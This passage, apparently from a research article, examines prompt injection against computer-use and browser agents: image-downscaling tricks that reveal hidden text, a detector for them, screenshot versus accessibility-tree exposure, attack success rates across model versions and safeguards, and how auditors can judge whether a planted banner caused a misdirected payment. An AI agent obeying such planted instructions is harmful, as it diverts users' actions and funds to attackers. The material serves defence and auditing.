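The size of the image makes a large difference. In 58.75% of cases, averaged over four models, the model's description left out the instruction at 512 × 512 pixels but included it at 64 × 64. The figure was 5.60% when the smaller version was 336 × 336. Agents that work with large screenshots are probably less exposed, although software may shrink a picture before it reaches the agent.

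Zhao and colleagues also built a detector that an auditor could use on a saved image. It reads the image once at full size and nine times at reduced sizes, and raises an alarm if text consistently appears only in the smaller versions. In a separate test on one model, the detector reduced attack success from 61.4% to 24.3%, and from 42.5% to 15.0% when the attackers had adapted to it. It raised no alarms on 110 harmless images. JPEG compression and four other simple image treatments made almost no difference.

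### Screenshot or accessibility tree

If agents obeyed planted text less often in one format than in another, an auditor could take that into account. In the most direct comparison, Korgul and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Flash on the calendar site with the same kind of text injections, first with the accessibility tree alone and then with the tree and a screenshot. The agent clicked the attacker's link or button in 9 of 104 runs (8.7%) with the tree alone and in 11 of 105 (10.5%) with both. The difference was not statistically significant.

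The screenshot may still have an effect. With so few runs, the true change could be anywhere from a drop of about 6 percentage points to a rise of 10, and a rise that large would more than double the original rate. The planted text was also in the tree both times, so the screenshot could only add a second copy. The experiment therefore doesn't test what happens when the instruction reaches the agent only as pixels.

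VPI-Bench tested Sonnet 3.7 both as a computer-use agent and as a browser agent, which could also read the planted text in the HTML. The browser agent obeyed far more often on the shopping, travel and news sites, but less often in chat. The two set-ups also had different tools and test cases, and Anthropic's computer-use system had an extra layer of defence. The 100% rate for browser agents therefore doesn't measure how effective planted text is when an agent sees it only as an image.

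A better experiment would put the same instruction in the screenshot only, in the tree only, in both, and in neither. This would measure the separate effect of each format and the interaction between them, as in the earlier four-way tests.

### What current agents do

The latest models resist planted instructions much better than those tested in VPI-Bench, but a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the attacker had, whether the figure counts attempts or scenarios, and which safeguards were on. In Anthropic's computer-use test, an automated attacker refined its attacks and made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios. The table shows results with extended thinking, which lets the model reason before it acts. The Opus 4.6 percentages correspond to 11 and 8 of the 14 scenarios.

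| Model | Single attempts that succeeded, no safeguards | Scenarios with at least one success in 200 attempts, no safeguards | Same, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 50.0% | 57.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 28.6% | 28.6% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.82% | 28.6% | 21.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.54% | 7.1% | 7.1% |

The models improved a lot between Opus 4.6, whose card appeared in February 2026, and Opus 5 in July. In this test, the change of model made more difference than the safeguards. For Opus 4.8, the attacker succeeded in one more scenario with the safeguards than without them, probably by chance.

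The average also hides how uneven the risk is. Opus 5 had a serious weakness in one of the 14 scenarios, where about 15 of the 200 attempts worked, and no attempt succeeded in the other 13. If every attempt had an independent 0.54% chance of success, 200 attempts would succeed at least once in about 66% of scenarios.

Anthropic's browser test has 129 scenarios and allows 10 attack attempts in each. The agent encounters the attack in a screenshot or in text read from the page. Without safeguards, 3.70% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, and at least one succeeded in 11 scenarios. Mythos 5 did almost as well as Opus 5 in the computer-use test, but in the browser test without safeguards, 29.7% of attempts against it succeeded, and at least one succeeded in 71 scenarios. The attack success rate for a model in one setting is evidently a poor guide to its rate in another.

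No attack on either model succeeded with "auto mode", which combines the probes with a classifier that can block dangerous tool calls. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its headline on this result, but also notes OpenAI's admission that the problem may never be fully solved. With no successes in 129 scenarios, the true success rate in similar scenarios could still be as high as about 2%, and real attackers may find different scenarios.

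Anthropic compared models from several developers on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan that covers coding, tool use and graphical interfaces. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. With one attempt, the rates were 0.2% for Opus 5 and 3.1% for Sol. Anthropic ran the comparison itself, testing its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may include some. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, calls Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model so far on this benchmark.

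### A low rate doesn't explain a single case

A success rate is the probability that an agent obeys a planted instruction when it encounters one. An auditor wants to know the probability that a planted instruction caused a particular action the agent took. To calculate this from the success rate, the auditor also needs to know how often agents encounter planted instructions and how often they take the same action without one.

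Suppose a company's agent makes a million payments a year. It makes 1,000 of them from pages with a planted account number, and it also sends 50 payments to the wrong account through its own errors. If 17.8% of the planted numbers work, attackers divert 178 payments, which is 78% of the wrong ones. If 0.54% work, they divert about 5, or roughly 10%. A model with the lower rate prevents most of the thefts, but somebody still has to find out which 5 of the about 55 wrong payments went to an attacker.

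If an agent ignores more than 99% of planted instructions, an auditor who finds one in the saved screenshot has only weak evidence that it caused the agent's action. But if the agent sent money to the exact account in the banner, the low average success rate of planted instructions is a poor reason to dismiss the banner. An agent that misreads an invoice is very unlikely to produce the attacker's account number by accident.

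A low attack success rate also makes reruns less reliable. In the one scenario where attacks on Opus 5 worked, they succeeded about 7.5% of the time. If the agent followed a particular banner's instruction at that rate, ten reruns would have a 46% chance of never reproducing the payment, and the auditor might wrongly clear the banner. It would take 39 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing the payment at least once. Korgul and colleagues recorded this kind of variation when they tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on the same injection in two identical set-ups. In one run it clicked the link because the page contained an instruction to do so, and in the other it described the link as a distraction.

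If a payment happened, the banner's responsibility for it depends on how much the banner raised its probability. If the banner raised the probability from 0.01% to 7.5%, it made the payment 750 times as likely, and its leave-one-out score is $\ln 750 = 6.6$. The bold banner in the earlier example scored lower, at 3.81, although the agent obeyed it 90% of the time.
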